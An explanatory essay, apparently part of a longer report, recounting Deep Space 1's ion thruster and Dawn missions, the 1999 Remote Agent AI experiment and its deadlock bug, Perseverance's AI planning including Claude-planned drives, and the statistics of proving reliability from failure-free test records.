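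The accounts are compatible, since the inspection would have been useful whatever the reason for stopping. Brophy also thought the test had run long enough to give high confidence that the thrusters would not wear out on Dawn. Cancelling the test left some uncertainty about operation at low power, which a few more months of testing might have reduced cheaply.

NEXT took a long time to reach space. *Update of the NEXT Ion Thruster Service Life Assessment* reports that it ran for 51,184 hours and used 918 kilograms of xenon in ground testing, far more than the thruster on Deep Space 1 or Dawn achieved. It first flew on NASA's DART asteroid mission, where it ran for two hours in December 2021.

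### Trouble before launch

Deep Space 1 did not convince everyone. Brophy recalls that one of Dawn's project managers, under pressure over cost and schedule, badly wanted to remove the ion propulsion system. The chief systems engineer at Orbital Sciences, which built the spacecraft, complained about how complicated it was.

Dawn kept ion propulsion because it had no real alternative. Patel estimates that a mission to Vesta alone would have needed about 2,500 kilograms of chemical propellant instead of about 300 kilograms of xenon. It would also have needed a redesigned spacecraft, a bigger rocket and another year of travel. NASA canceled the mission in 2004 when the project proposed to save money by orbiting one asteroid and only flying past another. NASA restored it four days later, after Orbital gave up its fee so that Dawn could afford to orbit both.

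By October 2005 Dawn was over budget again and had technical problems, and NASA ordered most work to stop while an independent team investigated. Two of the main problems involved the ion propulsion system:

- **Xenon tanks.** In tests, tanks of the type Dawn was going to use burst at lower pressures than engineers had expected. Dawn's tank could hold 450 kilograms of xenon, over five times as much as Deep Space 1 had carried. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) stresses heat-treating the tanks' metal liners and finishing all qualification tests before accepting tanks for flight.
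- **Power units.** Two of the units that supplied electricity to the thrusters failed in tests, although their design came from Deep Space 1.

NASA canceled Dawn for a second time on 2 March 2006. Spaceflight Now put the expected cost at $446 million, against a limit of $373 million, and reported that NASA had already spent about $257 million. JPL appealed four days later.

A panel of senior NASA officials then reviewed the cancellation, and on 27 March the agency reinstated the mission. NASA's *DAWN Cancellation Reclama* (2006), the memo announcing the reinstatement, concluded that engineers had solved the most serious technical problems or had a credible way to solve them. It called the remaining risk typical for a mission of this complexity at that stage, but said NASA had been justified in considering cancellation.

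Dawn launched with 425 kilograms of xenon instead of 450 to solve the problem with its tanks. Rex Geveden, the NASA official who led the review, blamed the power unit failures on temperature changes caused by the test setup, not on a fault in the units.

Even so, NASA ordered JPL to test a power unit for 500 hours as soon as possible and report back within 90 days. This was sensible, because if the test setup really was to blame, a power unit in a better setup should run without trouble. But 500 hours is only about three weeks, long enough to reveal an early failure but not to show that the units would last for years.

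Deep Space 1 was least helpful as a precedent for the parts of Dawn that had little to do with the thruster. Patel describes long delays in developing fault protection, the software that detects problems and puts a spacecraft into a safe state. Orbital and JPL disagreed about how much analysis and testing it needed, and the project had to add people and simulators to finish it. Dawn's solar arrays unfolded after launch, but engineers later realized that if both had failed to, the spacecraft could not have turned itself to get enough power.

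### Entering orbit slowly

A spacecraft with a chemical engine usually approaches its target fast and has to slow down in a single burn. If the engine fails then, the spacecraft flies past and may never get another chance. In 2006 Spaceflight Now called the burn that would put the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter into orbit around Mars "make-or-break".

Before Dawn reached Vesta, its thrusters gradually changed its path around the Sun until it nearly matched Vesta's. The spacecraft therefore approached slowly enough that Vesta's weak gravity captured it on 16 July 2011. Dawn kept thrusting and spiraled down to its first main science orbit, where observations began on 11 August.

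This gave the team much more time to correct mistakes. Suppose a chemical engine has to change a spacecraft's velocity by 1,000 meters per second in half an hour. If it fails halfway through, the spacecraft is 500 meters per second short and there are only minutes to fix the problem. Rayman and colleagues expected Dawn's thruster to change the spacecraft's velocity by only about 5 meters per second each day at Vesta. If the thruster stopped for a day, the team would have to make up that 5 meters per second later.

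Dawn's team also gained experience during the flight. Rayman and colleagues expected entry into orbit to be especially low in risk because Dawn would have used its thrusters for so long by then. NASA put the thrust time needed to reach the first science orbit at 979 days, compared with 678 days for Deep Space 1's entire flight. By October 2008, Garner and Rayman report, Dawn had used 71.7 kilograms of xenon, almost as much as Deep Space 1 used in total. After that, most of the flight experience the team relied on came from Dawn itself.

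Before Dawn, Europe's SMART-1 had used electric propulsion to enter orbit around the Moon in 2004. Han's *Orbit Transfers for Dawn's Vesta Operations* also lists Japan's Hayabusa among the earlier missions that used electric propulsion. But navigators knew far more about the Moon's gravity than about Vesta's. Before Dawn arrived, astronomers knew the direction of Vesta's axis only to within about 8 degrees.

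The team dealt with this by lowering Dawn in stages. Its main science orbits were 3,000, then 950, then 475 kilometers from Vesta's center. At each one, navigators measured how Vesta's gravity affected the spacecraft and used the results to plan the next descent. They could take these measurements only while Dawn was coasting, because it turned off its transmitter during thrust to save power for the engine.

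The final descent was the most dangerous. Dawn had to pass through an orbit that took as long as one rotation of Vesta, a little over five hours. There, Vesta's uneven gravity pulls on a spacecraft in the same way at the same points in every orbit, so small effects add up. Han explains that this could have changed the size of Dawn's orbit quickly or tilted it further than the weak thrusters could correct. Dawn might then have passed repeatedly through Vesta's shadow, which could have ended the mission because its builders had saved money by not qualifying it for eclipses.

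Weak thrust made it easier to enter orbit safely, but it was a disadvantage in this part of the descent. JPL's existing tools for analyzing the effects of navigation errors could not handle the problem, so engineers had started building a new one two years before launch. For each possible plan, they simulated more than 1,000 descents with random errors in Dawn's position, its thrust and Vesta's gravity. They generally accepted a plan only if at least 99% of the simulated spacecraft could still reach the right orbit.

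The team then divided the real descent into ten sets of thrust commands, each based on new measurements and designed to return Dawn to the planned path. The team usually had three days to prepare a set, but twice it had only 36 hours. Dawn reached its lowest orbit on 12 December 2011. The team had reserved 40 days for problems at Vesta and planned to spend any unused days in this orbit. Dawn's stay there grew from a planned 60 days to almost five months.

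Dawn also left Vesta slowly. It started thrusting away on 25 July 2012 and escaped Vesta's gravity on 5 September (Garner, Rayman and Brophy, 2013, *In-flight Operation of the Dawn Ion Propulsion System Through Year One*). It entered orbit around Ceres in March 2015.

### Faults in flight

The flight tested Dawn's backup hardware as well as its thrusters. In 2011, as Dawn approached Vesta, a high-energy particle disabled a component in the ion propulsion system. The team switched to another engine and controller and had Dawn back to normal within hours of next contacting it.

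Almost the same thing happened on the way to Ceres on 11 September 2014. Rayman (2014), in *Dawn Journal*, explains that a particle hit the active engine's controller, which could then no longer move the valves that fed xenon to the engine. The engine ran normally for more than an hour as the pressure fell, then the controller shut it down. The main computer put the spacecraft into safe mode, a state in which it stops most activities and waits for instructions from Earth.

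This time Dawn also could not keep its main antenna pointed accurately at Earth, so the team had to use a much weaker radio signal. Rayman thinks the same burst of radiation probably caused this second fault. Messages took 53 minutes to travel to the spacecraft and back. After two days of failed attempts to correct the pointing, the team restarted the main computer, which fixed the problem.

Dawn resumed thrusting on 15 September with a different engine, controller and power unit. It had lost about 95 hours of thrust, or one-seventh of the 28-day margin. If its acceleration was close to the 2 meters per second per day that Rayman and colleagues had predicted for Ceres, the missed thrust would have changed its velocity by about 8 meters per second. The team had known that this part of the trip was unusually sensitive to lost thrust, so it had arranged to check on the spacecraft more often.

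The delay made little difference. JPL at first expected Dawn to enter orbit around Ceres in April 2015, a month late. By the end of October the team had designed a new approach that would get it there on 6 March. Dawn's first orbit would be larger than planned, but it would start observing from orbit within a week of the original date.

Deep Space 1 had only one engine, so it could not have recovered by switching to another. Dawn's recovery depended on spare equipment, slack in the schedule and a team that could respond quickly, none of which a long life test can supply. By 2014 Dawn had so much spare equipment that Rayman thought it could finish the mission with just one engine, one controller and one power unit.

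Dawn's reaction wheels, a more familiar technology, caused a more lasting problem. The spacecraft launched with four of these spinning wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using propellant. Rayman (2019), in *The Successful Conclusion of the Dawn Mission*, reports that three of them failed, which left the team to control the spacecraft's orientation with hydrazine jets. The mission ended when the hydrazine ran out on 31 October 2018. By NASA's estimate, Dawn still had about 14 kilograms of xenon.

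Dawn's ion engines fired for the last time on 21 June 2018 and were still healthy. A later paper also titled *In-Flight Operation of the Dawn Ion Propulsion System* (Rayman and Garner, 2018) reports that the engines ran for about 51,250 hours in total and used about 416 kilograms of xenon. The engines gave Dawn a delta-v of almost 11.5 kilometers per second, 2.7 times the total for Deep Space 1. They performed close to what engineers had predicted from tests and analysis before launch.

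### What later missions used

The thruster's success was not typical of the technologies on Deep Space 1. NASA had required the mission to test five of them, and Dawn used two.

| Technology required on Deep Space 1 | What Dawn used |
|---|---|
| Ion propulsion | The same thruster design |
| Small deep-space transponder | The same transponder |
| Solar arrays with lenses | Large arrays with cells over nearly their whole surface, so lenses had no role |
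| Autonomous navigation | Navigators on Earth, who used radio tracking and Dawn's pictures |
| Miniature camera and imaging spectrometer | A German camera and an Italian spectrometer adapted from other missions |

The transponder was probably the most widely used. Rayman and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most NASA missions beyond the Moon since Mars Odyssey in 2001 had carried it. Every deep-space mission needs a radio, and a project could adopt this one without changing its whole design.

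A successful test did not guarantee that the next mission would use the technology. The three technologies that Dawn did not use could still help other missions. For example, a version of the navigation software helped NASA's Deep Impact mission hit a comet in 2005.

Dawn was the only science mission to use the NSTAR thruster design, but Deep Space 1 and Dawn helped make solar-powered electric propulsion a normal choice for missions that need a large delta-v. NASA's Psyche spacecraft, launched toward a metal-rich asteroid in 2023, instead uses Hall thrusters, which accelerate ions without grids.

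A change in NASA's accounting also helped ion propulsion. Brophy recalls that project managers once had little interest in an engine that could save money on a rocket, because their projects did not pay for the rocket. In the 1990s NASA began to count the launch as part of a mission's cost, which made lighter spacecraft much more attractive. The change came before Deep Space 1 flew, so the test flight cannot be the only reason Dawn used the thruster.

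The New Millennium Program lost its funding in the 2009 federal budget, while Dawn was still on its way to Vesta, so the program did not last long enough to repeat the success many times.

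## What happened when Deep Space 1 tested an AI system?

In May 1999 the Remote Agent, the AI system on Deep Space 1, ran for about 35 hours. It met all of NASA's objectives for the test. It also froze partway through because of a bug that had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground.

The Remote Agent resembles today's AI agents more closely than the ion thruster does, because it chose its own actions. NASA also tested it in stages before the flight, so its history shows which problems that testing caught and missed.

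### From goals to commands

Controllers usually run a spacecraft by sending it a long list of commands, each with a set time. The Remote Agent let them send goals instead. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues list only two goals for Deep Space 1: spend an hour a day working out where the spacecraft is, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The software had three main parts:

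1. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks.
2. The executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary software.
3. The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with what should have happened. If they did not match, it worked out what had probably failed and suggested a repair.

Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids. The planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software. It then had to schedule the pictures for when the engine was off and add turns to point the camera. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

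The executive then kept the camera on and sent the command for each picture. If the camera failed to turn on, Livingstone might suggest repeating the command or resetting a device. If no repair worked, the executive would drop the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and request a new plan that allowed for the broken camera.

Engineers wrote descriptions of the spacecraft and the rules for operating it, and the Remote Agent's general-purpose search programs used these to work out what to do. Unlike today's language models, the Remote Agent did not learn its behavior from data.

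### Limits on its power

NASA originally planned a larger role for the Remote Agent. From December 1995 its developers were part of the team writing the software that would fly the spacecraft. In March 1997 the project switched to software based on that of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and cut the Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days. NASA spent about $8 million on it in all.

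During the experiment, the Remote Agent could command the ion engine, the camera and a few other systems. Nobody would review its plans before it carried them out, but either controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut it off with a single command. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues say in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control helped persuade the project's managers that they could easily take the spacecraft back.

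The Remote Agent was supposed to gain autonomy in two stages. In a 12-hour trial, it would carry out a plan its developers had made on Earth, without using the ion engine. If that went well, it would make its own plans in a six-day test, with the engine running for about four days in total.

### Seven places to test

An autonomous system can meet far more situations than anyone can test, so the team started with the plans it expected to fly and tried variations on them, such as faults at different times. It ran most tests on cheap, fast simulators and saved the most realistic equipment for a few important cases. Bernard and colleagues list seven test platforms, ending with the spacecraft itself.

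| Platform | Realism | Speed | Ready for the Remote Agent | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Lowest | 35 times real time | August 1997 | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | Very low | 7 times real time | February 1998 | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Radbed | Low | Real time | April 1998 | Shared the Babybed's tests |
| Papabed | Medium | Real time | November 1998 | 10, run once |
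| Hotbench | High | Real time | March 1999 | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | High | Real time | April 1999 | 2 |
| Spacecraft | Highest | Real time | May 1999 | The flight |

The Hotbench contained spare flight hardware, and other parts of the project needed it too. The team managed only ten tests there in four weeks.

The team expected results from the simple platforms to hold on the realistic ones, because the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the spacecraft's software on all of them. Testing on the simple platforms was a reasonable way to check whether the Remote Agent would respond correctly to a broken camera. It was a riskier way to look for bugs that depended on exact timing, which those platforms did not reproduce well.

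The planner was particularly hard to test. Smith, Feather and Muscettola report in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that it had billions of possible inputs, and that running and analyzing just 289 test cases took six work-weeks. The team described the inputs with 20 parameters, chose a few values for each and made sure that every pair of values from different parameters appeared in at least one test.

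This method saves a lot of work but misses some combinations. Suppose a machine has three switches, each either on or off. Four tests are enough to try every pair of settings, but there are eight combinations of all three, so half of them go untested. The team found one bug in the planner by luck. It depended on three quantities at once: how long the engine took to start, how long remained until the next session of pictures, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn.

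In March 1999, two months before the flight test, the Deep Space 1 project decided it no longer wanted the Remote Agent to turn the camera off, because of the effect on temperatures. It also wanted only about 12 hours of thrust, not four days, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for its asteroid. The team had to compress the six-day plan into two days.

The shorter plan had less slack, so the planner more often had to undo earlier choices and try others, and sometimes it ran out of time. Bernard and colleagues also found that the tests had assumed turns would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour.

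The team did not have time to repeat all the tests for the new plan, so it worked out 25 moments at which a fault would force the planner to produce a differently structured plan, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened in flight.

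Real failures were unlikely during such a short experiment, so the team planned to simulate some by feeding the software false sensor readings, a technique called fault injection. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes the four simulated faults: a camera that would not turn off, an electronics unit that stopped working, a broken sensor and a small thruster stuck off.

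### Why the board refused to fix bugs

Until the end of 1998, the team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve each change to the software, and it rejected a growing share of requests. It turned down 18 of 66 overall, including 8 of the last 20 and 6 of the last 10.

The board had a good reason. Any fix, however small, could have unexpected effects elsewhere, so the team would need to test the whole system again. As the flight approached, there was less and less time for that. The board had to choose between a well-tested program with a known bug and a barely tested one that might have unknown bugs.

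It could often choose the first option because the team could plan the flight to avoid whatever triggered the bug. This worked for a two-day experiment whose conditions NASA largely controlled, but it would be much less useful for a system that had to deal with whatever came up over several years.

### Twenty hours in control

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May 1999. On 6 May a problem put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid flyby.

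With only one week left, managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial and go straight to the two-day test. Bernard and colleagues, like Nayak and colleagues, call this strong evidence that the project had come to trust the software, but the shortage of time might also explain the decision.

The Remote Agent started at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. The planner soon surprised the team by taking a much less direct route to its first plan than it had in a supposedly identical ground test the day before. The team later discovered that the file listing target asteroids on the spacecraft was different from the one used in the ground test.

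The planner still produced a correct plan, which Bernard and colleagues say demonstrated its robustness. But the last rehearsal had tested a slightly different problem from the one the planner faced in flight, and nobody had noticed.

The Remote Agent then responded correctly to the simulated camera fault by making a new plan. It turned the spacecraft, took pictures of asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours into the test, the team realized the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as expected.

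The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and most of the Remote Agent was still running. The team used low-level commands to collect more information and then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives. By late afternoon the team had found the cause.

In its announcement, JPL gave the Remote Agent much of the credit for diagnosing its own bug. But according to the technical reports, engineers made the diagnosis with the help of detailed records that the software sent to Earth. They could see at once from those records that the Remote Agent had stopped carrying out its plan, so they could rule out a single lost command as the cause.

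### How the software got stuck

The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer switches between as it runs them. The bug was a race condition, meaning the result depended on which thread reached a certain point first.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. In it, a thread checked a counter for new messages and paused if there were none. Suppose that two threads, A and B, take turns, each waiting for a message from the other. They can get stuck like this:

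1. A checks its counter and finds no new messages.
2. Before A can pause, the computer switches to B, which sends A a message. The message would restart A if A had already paused, but it has not, so the signal has no effect.
3. B pauses until A replies.
4. The computer switches back to A, which pauses because its check in step 1 found nothing.

Each thread is now waiting for the other and neither will ever continue, which is called a deadlock. Programmers can prevent it by putting A's check and pause in a critical section, a piece of code that other threads cannot interrupt, so that B cannot send its message between the two steps. The Remote Agent's code lacked a critical section at that point.

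The bug appeared only if the computer switched threads during a very short gap. Havelund and colleagues report that this never happened in over 300 hours of system testing on JPL's flight testbed. Even that much testing can easily miss a rare fault, and small differences in what else a computer is running can change the timing. One deadlock in flight is not enough to tell whether conditions on the spacecraft made it more likely or the team was just unlucky.

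Nicola Muscettola, one of the Remote Agent's developers, said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug, and called its appearance "an example of why we tested the software during space flight". That seems right. The flight exposed a serious fault, which did little harm because the team was watching around the clock and could take over. On a mission that relied on the Remote Agent, an engine that failed to stop could have pushed the spacecraft well off course before anyone noticed.

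The skipped 12-hour trial would probably not have revealed the bug, because it did not include onboard planning and the deadlock seems to have involved messages between the planner and the executive.

### What mathematical checking had already found

Engineers had a better way to look for this kind of bug, called a model checker. This program explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach, including states that arise only when threads run in an unusual order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a single test run tries only one of them, probably a common one.

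In 1997 a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried SPIN, a model checker, on part of the executive. The group first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. Checking the model took about another week, and each run lasted no more than 20 seconds. SPIN found five errors, and the developers agreed that testing would probably have missed them.

In one of those errors, a thread checked for new events and then paused, with a gap between the two steps. The group recommended a critical section. Two years later, the same mistake in another part of the executive caused the deadlock during Deep Space 1's flight.

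Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody caught the error. Developers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check had ended, and the group's job was to evaluate model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight.

After the deadlock, the Ames group wanted to see whether its methods could have found the bug. On the afternoon of Friday 21 May, some members began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these to colleagues on Saturday without saying where they thought the error was. By Sunday morning the colleagues had built a model, and the checker had found the deadlock.

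This is good evidence that analysis could have found the bug before the flight. However, the group already knew that communication between the planner and the executive had failed, and several members recognized the pattern from 1997. Anyone checking the whole program beforehand would have had far more code to cover and no such clues.

An easier precaution would have been to search all new code for the mistakes that SPIN had already found. People had made this mistake before, so they were likely to make it again.

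The Remote Agent's formal tests had concentrated on its descriptions of the spacecraft and only incidentally tested the general-purpose programs that used those descriptions. Bernard and colleagues concluded that engineers should check those programs mathematically where appropriate. This would be expensive, but later missions that reused the programs could share the cost.

### Finishing with the bug still there

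The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a patch for the deadlock. Overnight, in about 10 hours, the team also designed a new six-hour test for the remaining 30% of the objectives and tried both the test and the patch on the Papabed.

The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new test but refused to upload the patch, because they thought it had not been tested enough. They followed the same logic as the review board. The deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure that would save most of the objectives if it did.

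The second run took place on Friday 21 May, and the Remote Agent responded correctly to the other three simulated faults. But when it was time to start the ion engine, a message about the engine's state got lost before reaching the Remote Agent, so its record of what the engine was doing was wrong from then on. The mismatch was harmless, and the Remote Agent met the rest of its objectives.

The team already knew that a lost message could cause this. Repeating the messages regularly would have prevented the problem, but the team had decided that was beyond the experiment's scope. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had found out why the message disappeared.

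The software met 100% of its objectives, but that did not mean it was reliable. The objectives were to demonstrate specific abilities, such as making a plan on board or recovering from a fault. The software also had two unplanned problems in 35 hours. Smith and colleagues wrote that the planner had shown no faults in flight, but that they still had no objective measure of how reliable it was.

### From days to years

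Bernard and colleagues hoped teams on later missions would reuse the Remote Agent's reasoning programs and write new descriptions of their spacecraft. No later NASA mission seems to have adopted the whole system. Dawn used the ion thruster nine years after Deep Space 1's launch, but AI planning spread more slowly and mostly in new forms.

The next big step came in 2003, when NASA began flying the Autonomous Sciencecraft software on Earth Observing 1, another New Millennium satellite, which had already completed its main mission. The software searched the satellite's images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and could then change the schedule to take more pictures.

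The Autonomous Sciencecraft had more authority than the Remote Agent, which had pursued goals sent from Earth. It could add its own goals in response to the satellite's observations, and it stayed in use until the satellite was retired in 2017. The stakes were fairly low, since a bad choice of target would usually just waste an observation.

For its Mars missions, NASA began with planning software that ran on Earth. A JPL presentation lists MAPGEN, a planning tool for the rovers that landed in 2004, among the forerunners of the system that now runs on the Perseverance rover.

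That system, the Onboard Planner, took over Perseverance's schedule on 5 October 2023, more than two years after the rover landed. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that people on Earth had previously fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. These planners had to leave generous margins because they could not know exactly how long a task would take or how much energy it would need. The Onboard Planner can start a task early if the previous one finishes early.

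By December 2025 it had carried out more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the rover's scientific productivity rose by more than 10%.

Waldram (2025), in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*, dates the start of the Onboard Planner's development to 2016 and describes how JPL introduced its autonomous features in stages. This widened the AI's authority over Perseverance. The Onboard Planner has controlled a spacecraft for far longer than the Remote Agent did, and on a mission with much more at stake, but people still choose the activities it schedules.

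Perseverance's planner also uses a simpler method than the Remote Agent's. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that handles activities in order of priority and does not backtrack, so it never undoes an earlier choice to try another. The Remote Agent's planner did backtrack, and that caused many of its late problems in testing. The 1999 flight showed that a spacecraft could plan for itself, but it was little evidence that Perseverance's planner would work, so JPL had to test that planner separately.

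### Two drives with Claude

The most recent step used a very different kind of AI. Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December 2025 and 246 meters on 10 December, following routes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

Claude's job was to choose waypoints, the points along a route where the rover picks up new instructions. Human planners had done this for 28 years. A mistake can strand a rover, as NASA learned in 2009 when its Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

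JPL's engineers gave Claude orbital images, slope measurements and data from years of driving the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built each route from ten-meter segments, criticized its own work and revised it. Claude then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. At one narrow passage, the rover's drivers adjusted the route because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than orbital pictures did.

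The drives went well, and the engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend planning routes. But two drives are a small sample. People also corrected the routes beforehand, so the result is better evidence for Claude working with reviewers than for Claude working alone.

Claude had less authority than the Remote Agent did in 1999. The Remote Agent made plans in space and acted on them without anyone's approval, while Claude wrote a draft plan that engineers could change or reject. During the drive, Perseverance's older AutoNav software, not Claude, steered around obstacles between the waypoints.

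Eight months later, Loupia (2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that Perseverance was making nearly all its drives without direct human control. AutoNav steered the rover on those drives, and NASA was still testing AI to prepare routes.

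## How much can a clean record in low-stakes use prove?

Both of the drives that Claude planned for Perseverance went well, but two good drives prove very little. A planner that stranded the rover on half its drives would still complete two safely one time in four. Thousands of safe drives would be much stronger evidence, and how much stronger can be calculated statistically. When a failure has to be extremely rare, however, the number of clean trials needed to show that it is becomes impractical.

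### The rule of three

If a system has the same unknown chance, p, of failing on every trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

If p were large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. To find the largest value that remains, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for p:

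(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure. When the number of trials, n, is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Clean record | Trials | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's drives on Mars | 2 | 78% |
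| Deep Space 1's engine starts by June 1999 | 34 | 8.4% |
| Deep Space 1's engine starts by the end of the mission | 199 | 1.5% |
| A month of refund drafts, at 100 a day | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| A long trial of an AI agent | 300,000 | 0.001% |

The bound is a worst case. Deep Space 1's engine probably did not have an 8% chance of failing to start, but 34 clean starts are too few to rule that out.

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same and that the trials are independent, meaning one result does not change the odds of the next. Deep Space 1's starts were not independent. One piece of debris probably caused all 15 failures on the first day, so counting them separately would understate the engine's reliability. But the 34 clean starts that Rayman and colleagues report overstate it, because they begin after that day. For a mission about to launch a new thruster, it may be more useful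 to count thrusters than starts, and Deep Space 1 flew only one, which had trouble on its first day.

Statisticians can allow for failures that come in clusters. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat the chance that software fails again right after a failure as a separate unknown.

### From test hours to AI tasks

For a system that runs continuously, engineers can count hours instead of trials. The Remote Agent ran for over 300 hours on JPL's flight testbed without the deadlock that later stopped it in flight. By the rule of three, those hours were compatible with a deadlock rate as high as one per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one deadlock in a 20-hour flight is:

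1 − e^(−20/100) = 18%

A test record that looked reassuring could not rule out a nearly one-in-five chance of the failure that occurred about 20 hours into the flight.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a method that gives a single probability instead of a bound. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The formula gives the Remote Agent a 6% chance of failing in the next 20 hours. It also means that after any length of failure-free running, a program has an even chance of running that long again without failing.

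To show that an AI agent fails disastrously less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need 300,000 tasks without a disaster, because 3/n equals 1/100,000 when n is 300,000. An online shop whose agent handles 1,000 refunds a day would take 300 days to reach that number. If one disaster happened along the way, the shop would need about 474,000 tasks in total to support the same claim.

Even 300,000 tasks may prove much less than they seem to. If they consist of 3,000 kinds of request, each repeated 100 times, and the agent handles every request of the same kind in the same way, the shop has run only 3,000 independent trials. The bound is then one in 1,000, a hundred times weaker. Somebody also has to notice the failures, or the record will be clean whatever the agent does.

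### Why wear breaks the rule

Under the rule of three, all hours count equally, so ten thrusters running for 1,000 hours each count as much as one running for 10,000. That is badly wrong for a machine that wears out. If a thruster's grids always fail at 9,000 hours, every copy will pass a 1,000-hour test. NASA learned far more about wear by running one thruster for 30,352 hours and taking it apart than it could have from running 30 new thrusters for 1,000 hours each.

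Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are there from the start, and that failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. A constant failure rate is therefore a more reasonable assumption for software than for a thruster, as long as the program and its typical inputs stay the same, though a program that carries errors forward in its memory could still get worse with time. Developers can also run thousands of copies at once. Both are advantages for anyone testing an AI system.

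The machine that the software controls does wear out. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of the most serious recent crashes of Waymo's driverless cars and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, not an error by the self-driving software.

### Counting failures without their cost

A failure rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. The Remote Agent's harmless lost message and its harmful deadlock each count as one failure.

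Imagine two refund agents:

- Agent A makes a $20 mistake once in every 100 tasks, for an average loss of 20 cents per task.
- Agent B makes a $1 million mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, for an average loss of $10 per task.

Agent B is 50 times more expensive and could bankrupt the shop. But in a trial of 3,000 tasks, Agent A would make about 30 mistakes and Agent B would have a 97% chance of making none, so a manager who chose the agent with the cleaner record would almost certainly choose the wrong one.

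The shop should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure, based on how much it would cost. A few thousand tasks are plenty to measure how often small mistakes happen. The shop would do better to make ruinous mistakes impossible, for example by capping each refund, than to wait for enough clean tasks to show that they are rare.

### When the required rate is tiny

Software that flies a passenger aircraft has to be much more reliable than a refund agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

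Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. A single copy would take 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

They then considered several ways around the problem:

- **Extrapolating from bug fixes.** In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.
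- **Voting between separate versions.** If three teams write the same program and the majority answer wins, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. This would be extremely rare if they failed independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.
- **Testing faster than real time.** This can work for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. It does not help much with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

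The voting problem probably applies to AI models that check each other's work, because two models trained on similar data may well miss the same things.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion. They cite evidence that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer's good history isn't sufficient proof either. If ten earlier products all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11-in-12 chance of doing so. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft.

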